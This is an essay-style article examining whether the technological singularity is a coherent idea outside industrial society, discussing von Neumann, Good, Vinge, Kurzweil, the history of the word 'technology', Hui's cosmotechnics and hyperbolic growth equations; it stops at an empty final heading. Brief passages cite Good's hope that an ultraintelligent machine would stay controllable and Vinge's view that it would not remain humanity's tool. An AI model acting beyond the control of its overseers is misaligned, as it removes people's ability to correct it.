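# Whether the technological singularity makes sense outside industrial society

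## What the singularity is and what the objection says

The technological singularity is a predicted point or period at which technical change becomes so fast or so deep that human affairs cannot continue as before. In mathematics, a singularity is a point where a function stops behaving regularly, for instance because it grows without bound, and physicists place one at the centre of a black hole. Writers on the future borrowed the word in the middle of the twentieth century. It has since spread through science fiction, computer science and philosophy to business leaders. In July 2026 Sam Altman, the head of the AI company OpenAI, said that people were already living in the singularity.

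Much of the criticism of the singularity is about whether machines can think and whether computers will keep getting faster. Other critics argue from history that the idea makes sense only from inside an industrial society. An industrial society is one whose production depends on powered machinery, fossil or other large-scale energy, and organised research, as in Britain from about 1800 and much of the world since. In these critics' view, people in such a society mistake its peculiar habits for how all history works. Some critics go further and deny that the idea makes sense even within industrial society.

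In *Making AI Inevitable*, the political scientists Fisher and Severini (2025) compared people who expect advanced AI to transform society with people who doubt it. They concluded that the two camps disagree less about the technology than about the history and future of technical change. They based this on a close reading of well-known authors, which can show what each side takes for granted but not which side is right.

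### Four founding statements

The earliest commonly cited source on the singularity is Ulam's (1958) memoir of his friend, *John von Neumann 1903-1957*. Ulam recalled a conversation with von Neumann about the accelerating progress of technology and changes in the way people live, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race" after which human affairs could not go on as people knew them. Ulam did not date the conversation or separate von Neumann's words from his own.

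In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, the British statistician I. J. Good (1965) imagined a machine that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity, including designing machines. He expected an "intelligence explosion" to follow, and thought it more likely than not that someone would build such a machine before the end of the twentieth century.

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, applied the word "singularity" to machine intelligence. His *Miscellaneous nonfiction, and a bibliography* lists a January 1983 opinion piece in *Omni* magazine as his first printed attempt at the subject. Fisher and Severini report that in 1983 he was more certain that the singularity would come than of how it would happen. Ten years later, at a NASA-sponsored symposium, Vinge predicted in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that people would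 create greater-than-human intelligence between 2005 and 2030 and that the human era would end soon afterwards.

The most popular version of the idea comes from the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) defined the singularity as a future period in which technology changes so quickly and deeply that it transforms human life irreversibly. He expected it to complete a merger of human thought with technology, and he placed the steepest growth before the middle of the twenty-first century.

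These writers do not describe the same event. Vinge noted that von Neumann seemed to be thinking of "normal progress", whereas Vinge considered the superhuman mind essential. Without it, he thought, the world would only get more technical riches than it could properly absorb. If a century brought unlimited clean energy, an end to most disease and cities on Mars without producing a mind above the human level, von Neumann might well have called it a singularity, but Vinge would not.

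The predicted outcomes differ as much as the causes. Good opened his paper by claiming that human survival depends on building the ultraintelligent machine early, and he hoped the machine would be docile enough to explain how to control it. Vinge answered that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than people are the tools of rabbits. Kurzweil expected a world that is "still human", with no distinction left between person and machine. He also conceded that growth rates would stay finite, so history would only seem to break, to people who had not enhanced themselves. Altman's 2026 claim could be true of a period like the one Kurzweil described, but on Vinge's definition it would require that human models of the world had already failed.

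Shortened quotations have helped to hide these differences. When Kurzweil quotes Ulam's report of von Neumann's remark, he replaces some of the words with an ellipsis, and Fisher and Severini print the same shortened version. The missing words include "and changes in the mode of human life". Ulam's sentence describes both technology and the way people live as speeding up, but a reader who knows only the shortened version will think von Neumann was talking about technology alone.

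Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for the London think tank Sapience Project, took seriously the worry that this disagreement shows the concept is confused. He listed questions on which the accounts diverge, including whether the singularity is an event or a period, whether the new minds will be machines or altered humans, and whether there have been earlier singularities. He answered that all careful accounts of a singularity by the middle of this century share acceleration, discontinuity and superintelligence. That fits Vinge well, but it fits Kurzweil less well because Kurzweil's growth rates are finite. Von Neumann's remark doesn't mention superintelligence, although Eden treats it as the canonical definition of the discontinuity. Eden also granted that the term covers two very different scenarios, the rise of machine minds and the enhancement of human ones.

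Still, a word that different authors use in different senses is only ambiguous, and a reader can resolve the ambiguity by checking which author is using it. To show that the concept has no consistent meaning, a critic would have to take a particular version and show that it contradicts its own assumptions.

### The four assumptions

The historical objection works by picking out four assumptions behind the founding statements and tracing each to industrial society:

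1. Technology is one thing, and it accumulates.
2. One scale can measure its growth through all of history.
3. Improvement feeds further improvement without limit.
4. Rivals force one another to continue.

Von Neumann's own account is the best evidence for the critics. In his 1955 essay *Can We Survive Technology?*, he dated the acceleration to the industrial revolution, from the mid-eighteenth century on. He described that revolution as a growing supply of energy, means of control and communications, each of which made the other two more effective. He thought the parts of technology were so intertwined that nobody could stop one for long without stopping all technical progress. He also thought a ban on a dangerous technique would reward whoever broke it. His most important objection to prohibition was that it is "contrary to the whole ethos of the industrial age".

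Three of the four assumptions appear in his essay, and he tied them to a period that had a beginning. He did not say that Roman engineers or Chinese ironmasters had lived under the same pressures. He also held only a weaker form of the third assumption. He argued that faster machinery had so far mostly spread operations over larger areas, because human reaction times and habits set the pace of most processes, and that this expansion would soon reach the limits of the earth's size.

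The second assumption, a single scale, is older than this use of the word "singularity". As Fisher and Severini recount, the American historian Henry Adams derived a "Law of Acceleration" for technical change in general from the doubling rate of coal extraction in 1904. He later extended the law to thought and predicted that progress would become a straight line to infinity by 2025 at the latest. This is a clear example of what the critics have in mind, because Adams turned a statistic about an industrial fuel into a measure of the human mind. Kurzweil's curve, which runs back past the first humans to the origin of life and beyond, does not rest on coal, but it also assumes that very different achievements can be plotted on one line.

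The versions depend on these assumptions to different degrees, so no single argument can refute them all. Good's proposal needs the third assumption but hardly relies on the second. Proof that a stone axe and a steam engine cannot be ranked on one scale would undermine Kurzweil's main evidence without affecting Good's proposal. Vinge based his dates on a few decades of progress in computer hardware, an industrial record that does not cover the Bronze Age. His confidence that nobody could prevent the singularity came from the fourth assumption.

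### Three verdicts

Critics who say the singularity "makes no sense" outside industrial society can mean different things. A concept is *incoherent* if it has no consistent meaning, so no possible state of the world would fit it. It is *industry-bound* if it is meaningful but applies only under the conditions of industrial society. An event is *contingent* if it happened, or may happen, without being inevitable.

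Bank runs illustrate the difference between an incoherent prediction, a concept that applies only in some societies, and an event that may or may not happen. In a bank run, depositors hurry to withdraw their money because they see others doing so, and a bank that has lent most of the money out cannot pay them all. A prediction that every depositor will withdraw everything while every deposit stays in the vault is incoherent, because nothing could count as that happening. The ordinary concept of a bank run is coherent, but it applies only where there is banking. A village where each family keeps its own grain in its own jars cannot have a run, because nobody there holds a claim on a common store. Even where banks exist, a run may never happen. Many banks never suffer one, and governments that insure deposits have made them rare.

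As the example suggests, an event can be both contingent and dependent on certain conditions. Only a verdict of incoherence rules out the others. Each verdict also needs different evidence. To show that the singularity is incoherent, one has to analyze what the idea means, and archaeology can't settle that. To show that it depends on industry, one has to study societies without industry and find out what they lacked. Showing that it is contingent requires cases in which people could have taken another course, or did.

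Vinge has at least the beginning of a defence against the charge of incoherence, because he described what the world would look like if he were wrong, which gives his prediction some content. Hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because people would be unable to automate the design work needed for further progress. There would be very powerful machines, but none would ever "wake up". People would probably remember the time as a golden age, and it would also be the end of progress. He may have described success less clearly, since an observer could not easily check whether the world had reached a point at which "our models must be discarded".

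The founding source contains a hint of contingency, because von Neumann thought that people might lose interest in the science behind the accelerating technology. Immediately before the remark about the singularity, Ulam reports von Neumann's worry that civilisation might come to value abstract science less, that present curiosities might cease and that other things might occupy the human mind.

### Where a concept comes from and where it applies

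Even if the critics are right about the origin of all four assumptions, that would not show that the concept is false, or even that it is useless for other periods. Drawing either conclusion from the origin alone would be the genetic fallacy, which is judging a claim by its source instead of by the reasons for it.

Whether a concept applies to a society depends on the conditions there, not on when the word was invented. "Inflation", for example, took on its monetary sense only in the nineteenth century, and the price indices that economists use to measure it are modern too. Yet the word correctly describes what happened in the Roman Empire, where third-century emperors put less and less silver into their coins, prices rose, and in 301 the emperor Diocletian set maximum prices for a long list of goods. It fits because Rome had the conditions that the concept requires: coins, sellers who quoted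 prices in them, and a mint that kept issuing more. The concept does not apply to people who use no money at all.

We can apply the same test to the singularity by asking what each version requires and whether a given society had it. Good's version requires minds that can redesign minds, which no society on record, industrial or otherwise, had when he wrote. Kurzweil's version requires that technical achievements form a series, which might be true of pottery and shipbuilding as well as chip design.

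The critics still have a good point. People who form a concept while looking at one kind of case may build features of that case into it without noticing, as Adams did with coal. The concept's origin is therefore a reason to check it, and anyone who applies it to a new setting must show that the conditions it depends on hold there too. By the same reasoning, defenders cannot support the idea by citing its pedigree, such as the remark John von Neumann may have made.

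### What depends on the answer

The objection matters first because it affects whether past growth is evidence about the future. If human technical ability has risen along one accelerating curve since the first farmers, the last two centuries continue a very long pattern, and a forecaster can draw on some ten thousand years of history. If the acceleration depends on industry, the same graph supports a much weaker forecast. She then has about 250 years of history from something close to a single case, since the industrial societies copied one another, and the pattern may end when it loses the fuel, institutions or interest that sustained it.

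Another question is whether people must adapt to a technological race or are choosing to have one. Vinge thought that laws against superhuman machines would merely ensure that somebody else built them first. If such rivalry is part of human nature, a government that holds back is choosing to lose, but if it comes from particular institutions, people can change them. Fisher and Severini argue that belief in a coming transformation itself creates pressure to get there first, much as a rumour can start a run on a sound bank. If so, forecasters who call the race unavoidable are helping to cause it.

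Von Neumann's record as a forecaster is relevant to both matters, though only as an anecdote. Ulam writes that von Neumann drew on his enormous knowledge of history to view the future by "a sort of analytic continuation", a mathematical term for extending a function beyond the region where it was first defined. Most of his guesses about the political events that led to the Second World War, and about the fighting, proved right. After 1945 he thought another calamity was extremely likely and almost immediate, but it did not come. Ulam suspected that von Neumann had taken too exclusively rational a view of historical events, perhaps because he relied too formally on game theory, the mathematics of strategic choices among rivals, which he had done more than anyone to create.

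## Whether "technology" names one thing

In Ulam's account, von Neumann spoke of the accelerating progress of technology. The word "technology" entered everyday English only in the 1930s, when von Neumann was already a professor in Princeton, and several historians of the word doubt that it names a single thing. If they are right, there is a problem with the first of the four assumptions, that technology is one thing and accumulates, even before anyone tries to measure how fast it grows.

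### From a field of study to a force in history

The American cultural historian Leo Marx (2010), in *Technology*, a revision of a 1997 essay, traced how the word's meaning changed. It entered English in the seventeenth century from the Greek *technē*, an art or craft, and the ending *-ology*, a branch of learning. A technology was a treatise on the mechanic arts, as people then called the practical crafts, or the study of them. The word referred to the study of crafts such as glassmaking, just as geology refers to the study of rocks, so nobody would have said that technology was speeding up.

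In his *Elements of Technology* (1829), Jacob Bigelow, a physician who taught at Harvard, used "technology" to mean the field of study. He hardly used the word inside the book, which he republished in 1840 as *The Useful Arts*. Marx and other historians had credited him with anticipating the modern sense, a claim Marx later had to withdraw. The founders of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, in 1861, also had technical education in mind.

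The strongest evidence is the absence of the word "technology" from texts where a modern reader would expect it. When Arnold Toynbee lectured on the industrial revolution in 1880 and 1881, he spoke instead of "mechanical discoveries", "improvements" and "inventions". The *Encyclopaedia Britannica* of 1911 has no entry on technology. Karl Marx came close to the modern idea in the 1860s, in a long footnote to *Capital* where he called for a critical history of technology, but in the chapter itself he wrote mostly of machines and machinery.

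The modern sense of "technology", meaning the mechanic arts as a whole, reached American scholars around 1900, largely from Germany. Schatzberg (2006), in *Technik Comes to America*, found that the economist Thorstein Veblen met the concept of *Technik* in German social theory and brought its meanings into the English word. Schatzberg judged that most of Veblen's readers missed the subtleties of his concept. In the late 1920s, the historian Charles Beard tied technology firmly to progress and gave it a determinist reading, on which technical change follows its own course and shapes society more than society shapes it. Leo Marx places Beard beside Veblen at about 1900, but Schatzberg's date fits better with Beard's 1927 article on technology and political science. If Schatzberg is right, American scholars had the modern sense of the word for some twenty years before Beard linked it to inevitable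 progress, and some writers have resisted that link ever since.

Leo Marx argues that people needed a new word because industry had opened a "semantic void", which no existing term filled. His example is a speech Senator Daniel Webster gave at the opening of a stretch of railway in New Hampshire in 1847. Webster called the era "altogether new" but largely gave up trying to describe it. "Machine" was too narrow a word for a railway network, and "mechanic arts" suggested manual workers, whom educated people had looked down on since antiquity. "Technology" sounded scientific and didn't bring such workers to mind.

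Tympas (2015), in *On the Hazardousness of the Concept 'Technology'*, ties the word even more closely to industry. He doubts that it filled a gap in the language, and argues that it developed along with industrial capitalism. A steam engine linked the stoker's work to the weaver's, so employers and economists could treat very different arts as amounts of the same thing, labour. Electricity networks then extended these links across whole countries, and the word became popular once they were in place. The timing fits his argument but is weak evidence for it, because many other things also spread between 1900 and 1930.

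People could think of the crafts as a group before 1900, and "mechanic arts" is a collective name for them. In the 1120s Hugh of Saint Victor, who taught in Paris, listed seven mechanical arts: making cloth, making arms and buildings, commerce, farming, hunting, medicine and theatre. A modern list of technologies would leave out theatre and probably commerce, so the group's membership has changed. Hugh's list also did not treat the arts as a single quantity. The singular noun "technology" made it natural to speak of a quantity that rises at some rate, and singularity forecasts depend on that way of speaking.

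### Where a railway ends

A locomotive is easy to point at, but Leo Marx observed that it makes up only a small part of a working railway. The rest includes:

- other equipment, such as carriages, stations, yards, bridges, tunnels, signals and a huge network of track;
- a business corporation with a large amount of capital;
- specialised knowledge, including railway engineering and telegraphy;
- a trained workforce of engineers, firemen, telegraphers, brakemen and conductors, large enough to keep trains running day and night all year;
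- changes in public institutions, such as standard track gauges and a national system of time zones.

A railway's hardware does nothing without staff, and its trains cannot run on another company's track if the gauges differ. Yet most people who call the railway "a technology" are thinking of the hardware. Marx found it similarly hard to decide what belongs to automotive technology. The engine and the body do, and presumably so do the assembly line and the engineers. Dealers, roads, rubber plants, steel mills and the mines that supply them are harder to place, and so is the oil industry, which the car industry gave rise to and which at one point probably outgrew it. He compared estimating the impact of cars on American society to estimating the impact of the bones on the human body.

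Something can be real without having a clear boundary, as a mountain is. But an unclear boundary becomes a problem when someone treats a technology as a cause. American railway companies divided the country into time zones in 1883, and Congress put them into law only in 1918. If the zones are part of the railway, then "the railway changed how Americans kept time" means that the railway changed itself. If they are not, the sentence is shorthand for a decision by company managers, and a historian can look up who made it and why.

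Marx overstates his case when he presents these mixed systems as a novelty of the railway age. The historian Lewis Mumford called the organised labour that built the pyramids the first great machine, but Marx rejects this view in a footnote because it leaves out physical equipment. That objection doesn't apply to Rome's aqueducts. Frontinus, who took charge of them in AD 97, described a standing workforce of about seven hundred slaves, laws protecting the channels, and standard sizes of pipe for measuring out each customer's share. It is as hard to say where the aqueducts stop and the Roman state begins as it is to draw a boundary around the railway. Industrial societies have many more such systems, but the difficulty of defining their boundaries is older.

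### The charge of reification

Reification means treating a set of human activities and relations as if it were a thing with powers of its own. Leo Marx took the idea from the philosopher Georg Lukács and argued that "technology" is easily reified because the word is so general. People picture nuclear technology as reactors and bombs, and information technology as computers and phones. They overlook the owners, managers and officials who decide what to build and who may use it. Speakers then make "technology" the subject of an active verb, as when they ask where technology is taking us, and the objects seem to have made those decisions themselves.

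His example is the stock claim in American history that the cotton-picking machine transformed the southern farm economy and set off the Great Migration of black farm workers to northern cities. The claim leaves out the landowners who bought the machines and the laws and customs that left the workers with so little. It also gets the order of events wrong. The migration was under way by the First World War, and International Harvester did not build mechanical pickers in quantity until the 1940s. In the 1930s the federal government paid planters to grow less cotton, and many responded by evicting tenants. A historian who begins with people and their reasons is more likely to notice this than one who begins with the machine.

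An obvious reply is that a cause does not have to be an agent, as when a flood destroys a bridge. Once planters could buy mechanical pickers, they dismissed workers they would otherwise have needed at harvest. A history that mentioned only the planters' wishes would leave out part of the cause.

Marx has a better argument against "technology" in general than against particular machines. People have devised some technique for nearly everything they do, so saying that technology caused an event is rather like saying that human behaviour caused it, which is hard to deny but uninformative. He concluded, "Technology, as such, makes nothing happen." That is persuasive if someone says only that technology caused the event. But economists often explain things by totals. A growing population can push up the price of land, even though "population" is only a name for many separate people, because a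 demographer can count them without looking at land prices. The same defence would work for technology if someone could measure it independently of the changes it is supposed to explain.

### A forecast without the word

One way to test how much a singularity forecast depends on reification is to replace the word "technology" with more specific nouns. In Kurzweil's definition, technology transforms human life. With people, firms, machines and budgets in its place, the forecast reads roughly as follows.

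ASML, a Dutch company, builds machines that print circuits on silicon. TSMC, in Taiwan, buys the machines and uses them to make chips designed by Nvidia. Companies such as OpenAI buy the chips with money from customers and investors and use them to train AI programs. Engineers at several of these firms then use the programs to write software and help design the next chips. If each round makes the engineers more productive, and if investors and governments keep paying for larger research budgets, each round will take less time than the last. Eventually the results will change other people's lives so quickly and thoroughly that nobody can undo the changes.

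This is still a startling prediction. Its central loop, in which people use a product to improve the means of making that product, does not depend on the word "technology". The prediction is also coherent, even if it is a mistake to treat technology as a single thing.

However, the forecast no longer sounds inevitable once "technology will keep accelerating" becomes "investors will keep raising budgets", because investors could stop. A line on a graph can be very steady because people are working to keep it steady, as they did with the accuracy of nuclear missiles. The rewritten forecast also covers less. It concerns chips and programs, and a claim that farming or medicine will change just as fast would need its own list of people and budgets. The rewriting weakens Kurzweil's long curve most, because the maker of a stone axe had no part in any loop that includes TSMC, and the original sentence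 connected them mainly by using the word "technology" for both.

The test barely changes Good's idea of an intelligence explosion, because he wrote about a machine that designs machines and had little need for a general term. His proposal also poses some difficulty for Marx's claim that people wrongly treat machines as agents, since Good's machine would design its own successor, which a mechanical cotton picker never did. Marx could answer that somebody would still own the machine, pay for its electricity and choose whether to build what it designed. That answer holds as long as the owners really do make that choice.

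Avoiding the word "technology" does not solve the problem by itself. Marx points out that Henry Adams apparently never adopted the word, preferring "energy", "power" and "forces", which Marx considers more accurate. Yet in 1907 Adams predicted that every American alive in 2000 would know how to control unlimited power and would think in complexities that no earlier mind could imagine. This is close to a singularity forecast, except that Adams gave "power" the role that others gave to technology.

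### Hui's many technologies

Leo Marx objected to treating technology as a thing, and the philosopher Yuk Hui objects to treating it as a single thing. Hui (2016), in *The Question Concerning Technology in China*, argued that scholars in both East and West have tacitly accepted that there is one kind of technology, with the same functions in every culture. Hui (2017), in *Cosmotechnics as Cosmopolitics*, set out two opposed statements. The first is that technology is universal among humans, since all peoples extend their memory and their bodies with tools. The second is that particular views of the cosmos make each people's technology possible and also limit it, so there are many technologies.

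Hui defends the second statement with the concept of cosmotechnics, which he defines as the unification of the cosmos and the moral through technical activities. He claims that when people make and use things, they also act out a view of how the world is ordered and how one ought to live in it, and that this view differs between cultures. In Chinese thought, he finds this unification in the relation between *dao*, the way, and *qi*, here meaning a tool or vessel.

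Hui's main illustration is a story from the *Zhuangzi*, an ancient Daoist book. A butcher named Pao Ding explains to a duke how he cuts up an ox. A bad butcher hacks through bone and needs a new knife every month, and a good one cuts through tendon and needs one every year. Pao Ding has used the same knife for nineteen years, and it is still as sharp as new because he has learned to follow the gaps already in the ox. The duke replies that he now knows how to live. In Hui's reading, the butcher perfects his work by following the *dao*, which no better knife or greater skill could replace. A culture that took the story as its model of technical excellence would not measure progress by the power of its tools.

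Hui has repeatedly attacked the singularity. In 2017 he described a world synchronised by a belief in progress towards it, and said that reopening the question of technology means refusing this uniform future as the only option. In *Singularity Vs. Daoist Robots*, a 2020 interview in *Noema*, he opposed converging on a "quintessentially Western singularity" and named Kurzweil among those who want a single global system. In *ChatGPT, or the Eschatology of Machines* (2023), he called the singularity a myth, misleading and harmful when people present it as the near future. He thinks that expectations of an end time, which he traces to the biblical view of history, hinder the understanding of AI. He also argued for a broader concept of intelligence in *On the Limit of Artificial Intelligence* (2021).

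Hui argues that the idea of the singularity grew out of one tradition and that people could choose differently. This makes the singularity contingent in the sense used here, but not meaningless, since nobody would need to refuse a future that could not happen.

Hui's historical evidence does not fully support his conclusion. The butcher's story shows what one group of philosophers admired, and Hui himself warns that it is a single ancient example and that the argument needs a much longer historical view. Chinese craftsmen also did much that European engineers would have recognised. In the eleventh century, for example, Su Song built an astronomical clock tower with a waterwheel, an escapement and a chain drive. Hui also contrasts Chinese medicine, which seeks harmony in the body, with modern Western medicine, which treats the body mechanically, but this compares an old tradition with a new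 one. Until a few centuries ago European doctors, following Galen, also treated illness as an imbalance, in their case among four humours. The difference Hui sees between East and West may really be a difference between medicine before and after modern science. That would fit the view of critics who blame industrial society better than it fits his own claim about cultures.

Techniques also spread without the beliefs that surrounded them. The physician Ge Hong, writing in the fourth century, recommended soaking sweet wormwood in water and drinking the juice to treat fevers. In the early 1970s, the Chinese chemist Tu Youyou drew on his recipe to extract artemisinin, which is now used to treat malaria. The drug poisons the parasite whether or not the patient believes in *yin* and *yang*. Beliefs had more influence on which plants people tried, and why.

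Pavanini, in *Cosmotechnics from an anthropotechnological perspective*, identifies a tension between Hui's claims that all cultures are technical and that their techniques differ. Comparing technology with language eases some of this tension, since every human society has language even though there are thousands of languages. Linguists can study the general capacity for language, but a forecast that it will reach infinite growth in 2045 would puzzle them, because the capacity has no direction of growth. The case for the singularity requires different peoples' techniques to develop in the same direction, in addition to a universal habit of making tools.

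Hui more or less concedes that technology today is a single thing. When his interviewer remarked that the main products of a Chinese cosmotechnics so far seemed to be gene-edited babies and a surveillance state, Hui did not offer a better example. He replied that better Chinese algorithms and phone networks would only add to the "mono-technological culture" that already exists. In the modern world, then, multiple technologies are something he hopes for. To find out whether they existed in the past, we have to look at societies that had no contact with each other.

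### What separate peoples invented

The long isolation of the Americas was something like an experiment on this question. People first arrived there during the last ice age, and apart from a brief Norse visit and perhaps a few voyages across the Pacific, their descendants had almost no contact with the rest of the world until 1492. None of the first migrants farmed, wrote or smelted metal. If each culture's technology followed only from its own view of the cosmos, we would have little reason to expect the same inventions in the Americas as elsewhere.

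Yet many of the same inventions did appear. People began farming independently in southwest Asia, China, New Guinea, Mexico, the Andes and eastern North America between about 11,500 and 4,000 years ago. Sumerian scribes were writing by about 3200 BC and Chinese diviners by about 1200 BC. Scribes in southern Mexico had developed a script by about 300 BC, and they cannot have learned the idea from either group. Smiths in the Old World were smelting copper by about 5000 BC, and Andean smiths learned to do so independently several thousand years later. Copper melts at 1,085 degrees Celsius everywhere, so anyone who wants to cast it has to build a fire that hot.

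A defender of Hui would look at what people did with these inventions. The earliest Sumerian tablets are mostly accounts, while the earliest substantial Chinese texts record questions to spirits and ancestors about harvests and wars. Andean smiths cared a great deal about colour and shine. They alloyed gold with copper and treated the surface so that only the gold showed, and the archaeologist Heather Lechtman has argued that it mattered to them that the surface gold came from within the object. This is a fairly good example of a cosmotechnics, better in some ways than the butcher, because the smiths left objects that a laboratory can analyse.

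Some societies also lacked inventions that a theory of fixed stages predicts they would have. The Incas governed an empire of perhaps ten million people without writing in the ordinary sense and kept their records on knotted cords. Mexican potters put working wheels on small clay animals, but nobody in Mexico built a cart, perhaps only because there were no oxen or horses to pull one. Separate societies found many of the same solutions, but not all of them and not in a fixed order.

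*Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), by the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas, lists 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently at about the same time. Newton and Leibniz each developed the calculus, Scheele and Priestley each isolated oxygen, and lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers on the telephone at the patent office on the same day in 1876. If one inventor had died young, another would apparently have reached the same result soon after.

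This list is weak evidence that technology has a path of its own, though it is often cited as proof, because the people on it were hardly independent in the way the Andes and China were. Nearly all of them worked in Europe or North America after 1600, read the same books and started from the same unsolved problems. Ogburn's own explanation depended on this shared background. The psychologist Floyd Allport, in a 1924 review titled *Social Change*, summed up Ogburn's thesis as the claim that existing culture supplies inventors with their materials and concepts and so makes inventions inevitable. On that account, the telephone was close to inevitable in America in 1876, but Peru in 1476 was not heading towards it, and the list gives no reason to think otherwise.

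Another gap in the evidence for convergence matters most for the singularity. Farming began at least half a dozen times. Repeated origins are good evidence that people living in settled groups will tend to farm, and reasonable evidence that some of them will smelt metal and keep written records. But industrial society began only once, so there is no such evidence for technological acceleration.

### Old inventions as parts of new ones

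Historians can accept most of Leo Marx's criticism and still want to keep the word. Schatzberg (2018), in *Technology*, agrees that the concept is a mess and complains that writers still confuse three modern meanings: the industrial arts, applied science and technique in general. His history begins three thousand years ago, with ancient Greek and then medieval debates about craft and its worth, and closes with a manifesto for rehabilitating the concept. He wants to rescue it from determinists, who think technology has ends of its own, and from people who reduce it to a mere means. He proposes a humanistic concept that gives due weight to craft skill and to the choices people make. Without such a concept, he argues, we cannot understand how human choices became embedded in the modern world.

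Schatzberg's repair would keep the word usable for Roman potters as well as software engineers, but it gives forecasters no trend to extrapolate. The economist W. Brian Arthur comes closer to providing one. In *The Nature of Technology* (2009), he distinguished three meanings of the word: a single means to a human purpose, such as a way of refining oil; a body of practices and components, such as electronics; and the whole collection of devices and practices available to a culture. Most arguments about "technology" switch between the first and third meanings.

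Arthur's theory connects them. He argued that each technology uses some natural effect, consists of parts that are themselves technologies, and can become part of later ones. None of this requires factories. When Gutenberg began printing in Mainz around 1450, he combined a screw press like those winemakers used, metal type that drew on goldsmiths' skills, an oil-based ink, and paper, a Chinese invention he could use without adopting any of its inventors' cosmology.

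Such a stock might grow faster as it gets larger because the number of possible combinations rises faster than the number of parts. Ten parts can form 45 different pairs, and twenty can form 190. Counting larger combinations as well, ten parts give 1,013 possibilities and twenty give over a million. Ogburn (1923), in *Social change with respect to culture and original nature*, had already compared the growth of culture to compound interest, because the size of the existing stock affects how often new inventions appear. He added that people discard some older forms and that change comes in jumps. Stocks can also shrink. Greek scribes stopped writing when the Mycenaean palaces fell around 1200 BC, and their descendants did without writing for some four centuries.

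A possible combination is not yet an invention, and most are useless. Arthur and the computer scientist Wolfgang Polak published a simulation of this process in 2006. Their program started with a simple logic circuit and joined circuits at random, keeping a result as a building block if it met a need on a list the researchers had written in advance. It eventually produced complicated circuits, including some that could add numbers, but only by building on simpler ones that had already met a need. Outside a computer, the needs have to come from people, and a society that has no use for the intermediate steps may never reach the later ones. Combination therefore happens in every period, but it does not determine how fast technology develops.

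Arthur made clear that inventors do the combining, and he compared the result to a coral reef, which grows out of the activity of small animals. He also sometimes wrote that technology creates itself out of itself, which looks like the reification that Leo Marx complained about. His theory suggests when it is reasonable to speak of technology as one thing, because parts can combine only if somebody has access to both. Before 1492 no smith could have joined an Andean method of gilding to a Chinese blast furnace, so the world contained at least two separate stocks of technology, and probably several more in places such as Australia and highland New Guinea. Sailors, traders and colonial governments joined them over the next four centuries, often by force, so "technology" in the singular became a fair description at about the time that people started using the word.

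## What would be singular about a singularity

Even if most of the world now shares one growing stock of techniques, that growth does not by itself imply a singularity, since forests and savings accounts also grow. Anyone who predicts a singularity must also explain what will be special about some point in the growth. Writers have given many different explanations.

Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, counted nine meanings of the term. Four describe kinds of growth: accelerating change, technology that improves itself, an intelligence explosion, and progress that becomes infinite. Another is a horizon beyond which nobody can predict the future. The other four are turning points: the arrival of superintelligence, a shift to a new form of organisation, a crisis of complexity, and the moment when growth is fastest and starts to slow down, which is nearly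 the opposite of infinite progress.

The AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2007) had already sorted the discussion into three schools, each with a core claim and a stronger one.

| School | Core claim | Strong claim |
|---|---|---|
| Accelerating change (Kurzweil) | Technical change feeds on itself, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change is coming | Change follows smooth curves, so forecasters can date new inventions fairly precisely |
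| Event horizon (Vinge) | Minds better than human ones will make the future stranger than most science fiction | Only an equal mind could predict what they will do, so the future after them is absolutely unpredictable |
| Intelligence explosion (Good) | Better minds can design better minds still | Each improvement sets off more than one other of similar size, until minds far above the human level run into physical limits |

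Yudkowsky observed that the core claims support one another while the strong claims tend to conflict. For example, a forecaster who extends Moore's law, the regular doubling of computing power on a chip, past the arrival of superhuman AI to 2099 is predicting something that the event-horizon school considers unpredictable. She is also assuming that the new minds will not improve chips any faster than human engineers did. Holding all three strong claims at once is therefore incoherent. Vinge avoids this conflict because he extended the hardware trend only to the first superhuman mind.

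Three things could be singular in these accounts. A quantity could become infinite, people could lose the ability to predict, or human affairs could break with their past.

### A quantity that becomes infinite

Let *y* be any quantity that grows, such as a country's output. Under ordinary compound growth, the increase each year is proportional to *y*, so the percentage rate stays the same. A small change to the equation lets the percentage rate rise as *y* gets larger:

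dy/dt = a·y^(1+b)

Here *a* is a constant and *b* measures how strongly size affects the percentage growth rate. Dividing the equation by *y* gives that rate, a·y^b, and we call its present value *g*. Growth is exponential if *b* is zero, because the rate never changes, and hyperbolic if *b* is above zero. Sandberg uses the same equation with a single exponent, φ, in place of 1+b.

To find out where this leads, divide both sides by y^(1+b) and integrate from the present, when *y* has the value y₀:

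y^(−b) = y₀^(−b) − a·b·t

As *y* grows, the left side shrinks, and it would be zero only if *y* were infinite. The right side falls steadily and reaches zero when t = 1/(a·b·y₀^b). Since a·y₀^b is the present growth rate, the time left before the quantity becomes infinite is

t = 1/(b·g)

For an economy growing at 2 per cent a year, *g* is 0.02. The economy never becomes infinite if b = 0. It becomes infinite in 100 years if b = 0.5 and in 50 years if b = 1. The table gives the size of each economy as a multiple of its present size.

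| Years from now | b = 0 | b = 0.5 | b = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 1.65 | 1.78 | 2 |
| 40 | 2.23 | 2.78 | 5 |
| 49 | 2.66 | 3.84 | 50 |
| 50 | 2.72 | 4 | infinite |
| 99 | 7.24 | 10,000 | – |
| 100 | 7.39 | infinite | – |

After 25 years the fastest of the three economies is only about a fifth larger than the slowest, although one will reach a singularity in another 25 years and another never will. Anyone fitting the equation to a short or unreliable historical record would therefore struggle to tell them apart. The date of the singularity is also very sensitive to *b*, and at b = 0.1 it is 500 years away.

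In other equations too, a small change can make the difference between finite and infinite growth. Sandberg gives two examples from the work of the roboticist Hans Moravec. If the percentage growth rate rises with the logarithm of the quantity, the quantity grows enormously fast but is finite at every date. If the rate rises with the square of the logarithm, the quantity reaches infinity in a finite time. Kurzweil discussed such equations with Moravec and Vinge and tentatively ruled out the faster ones, because he thought infinite information unlikely. That is a sensible reason to doubt that the faster equations hold for ever, but it isn't evidence of how fast knowledge is growing today.

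### Why the singularity can always seem near

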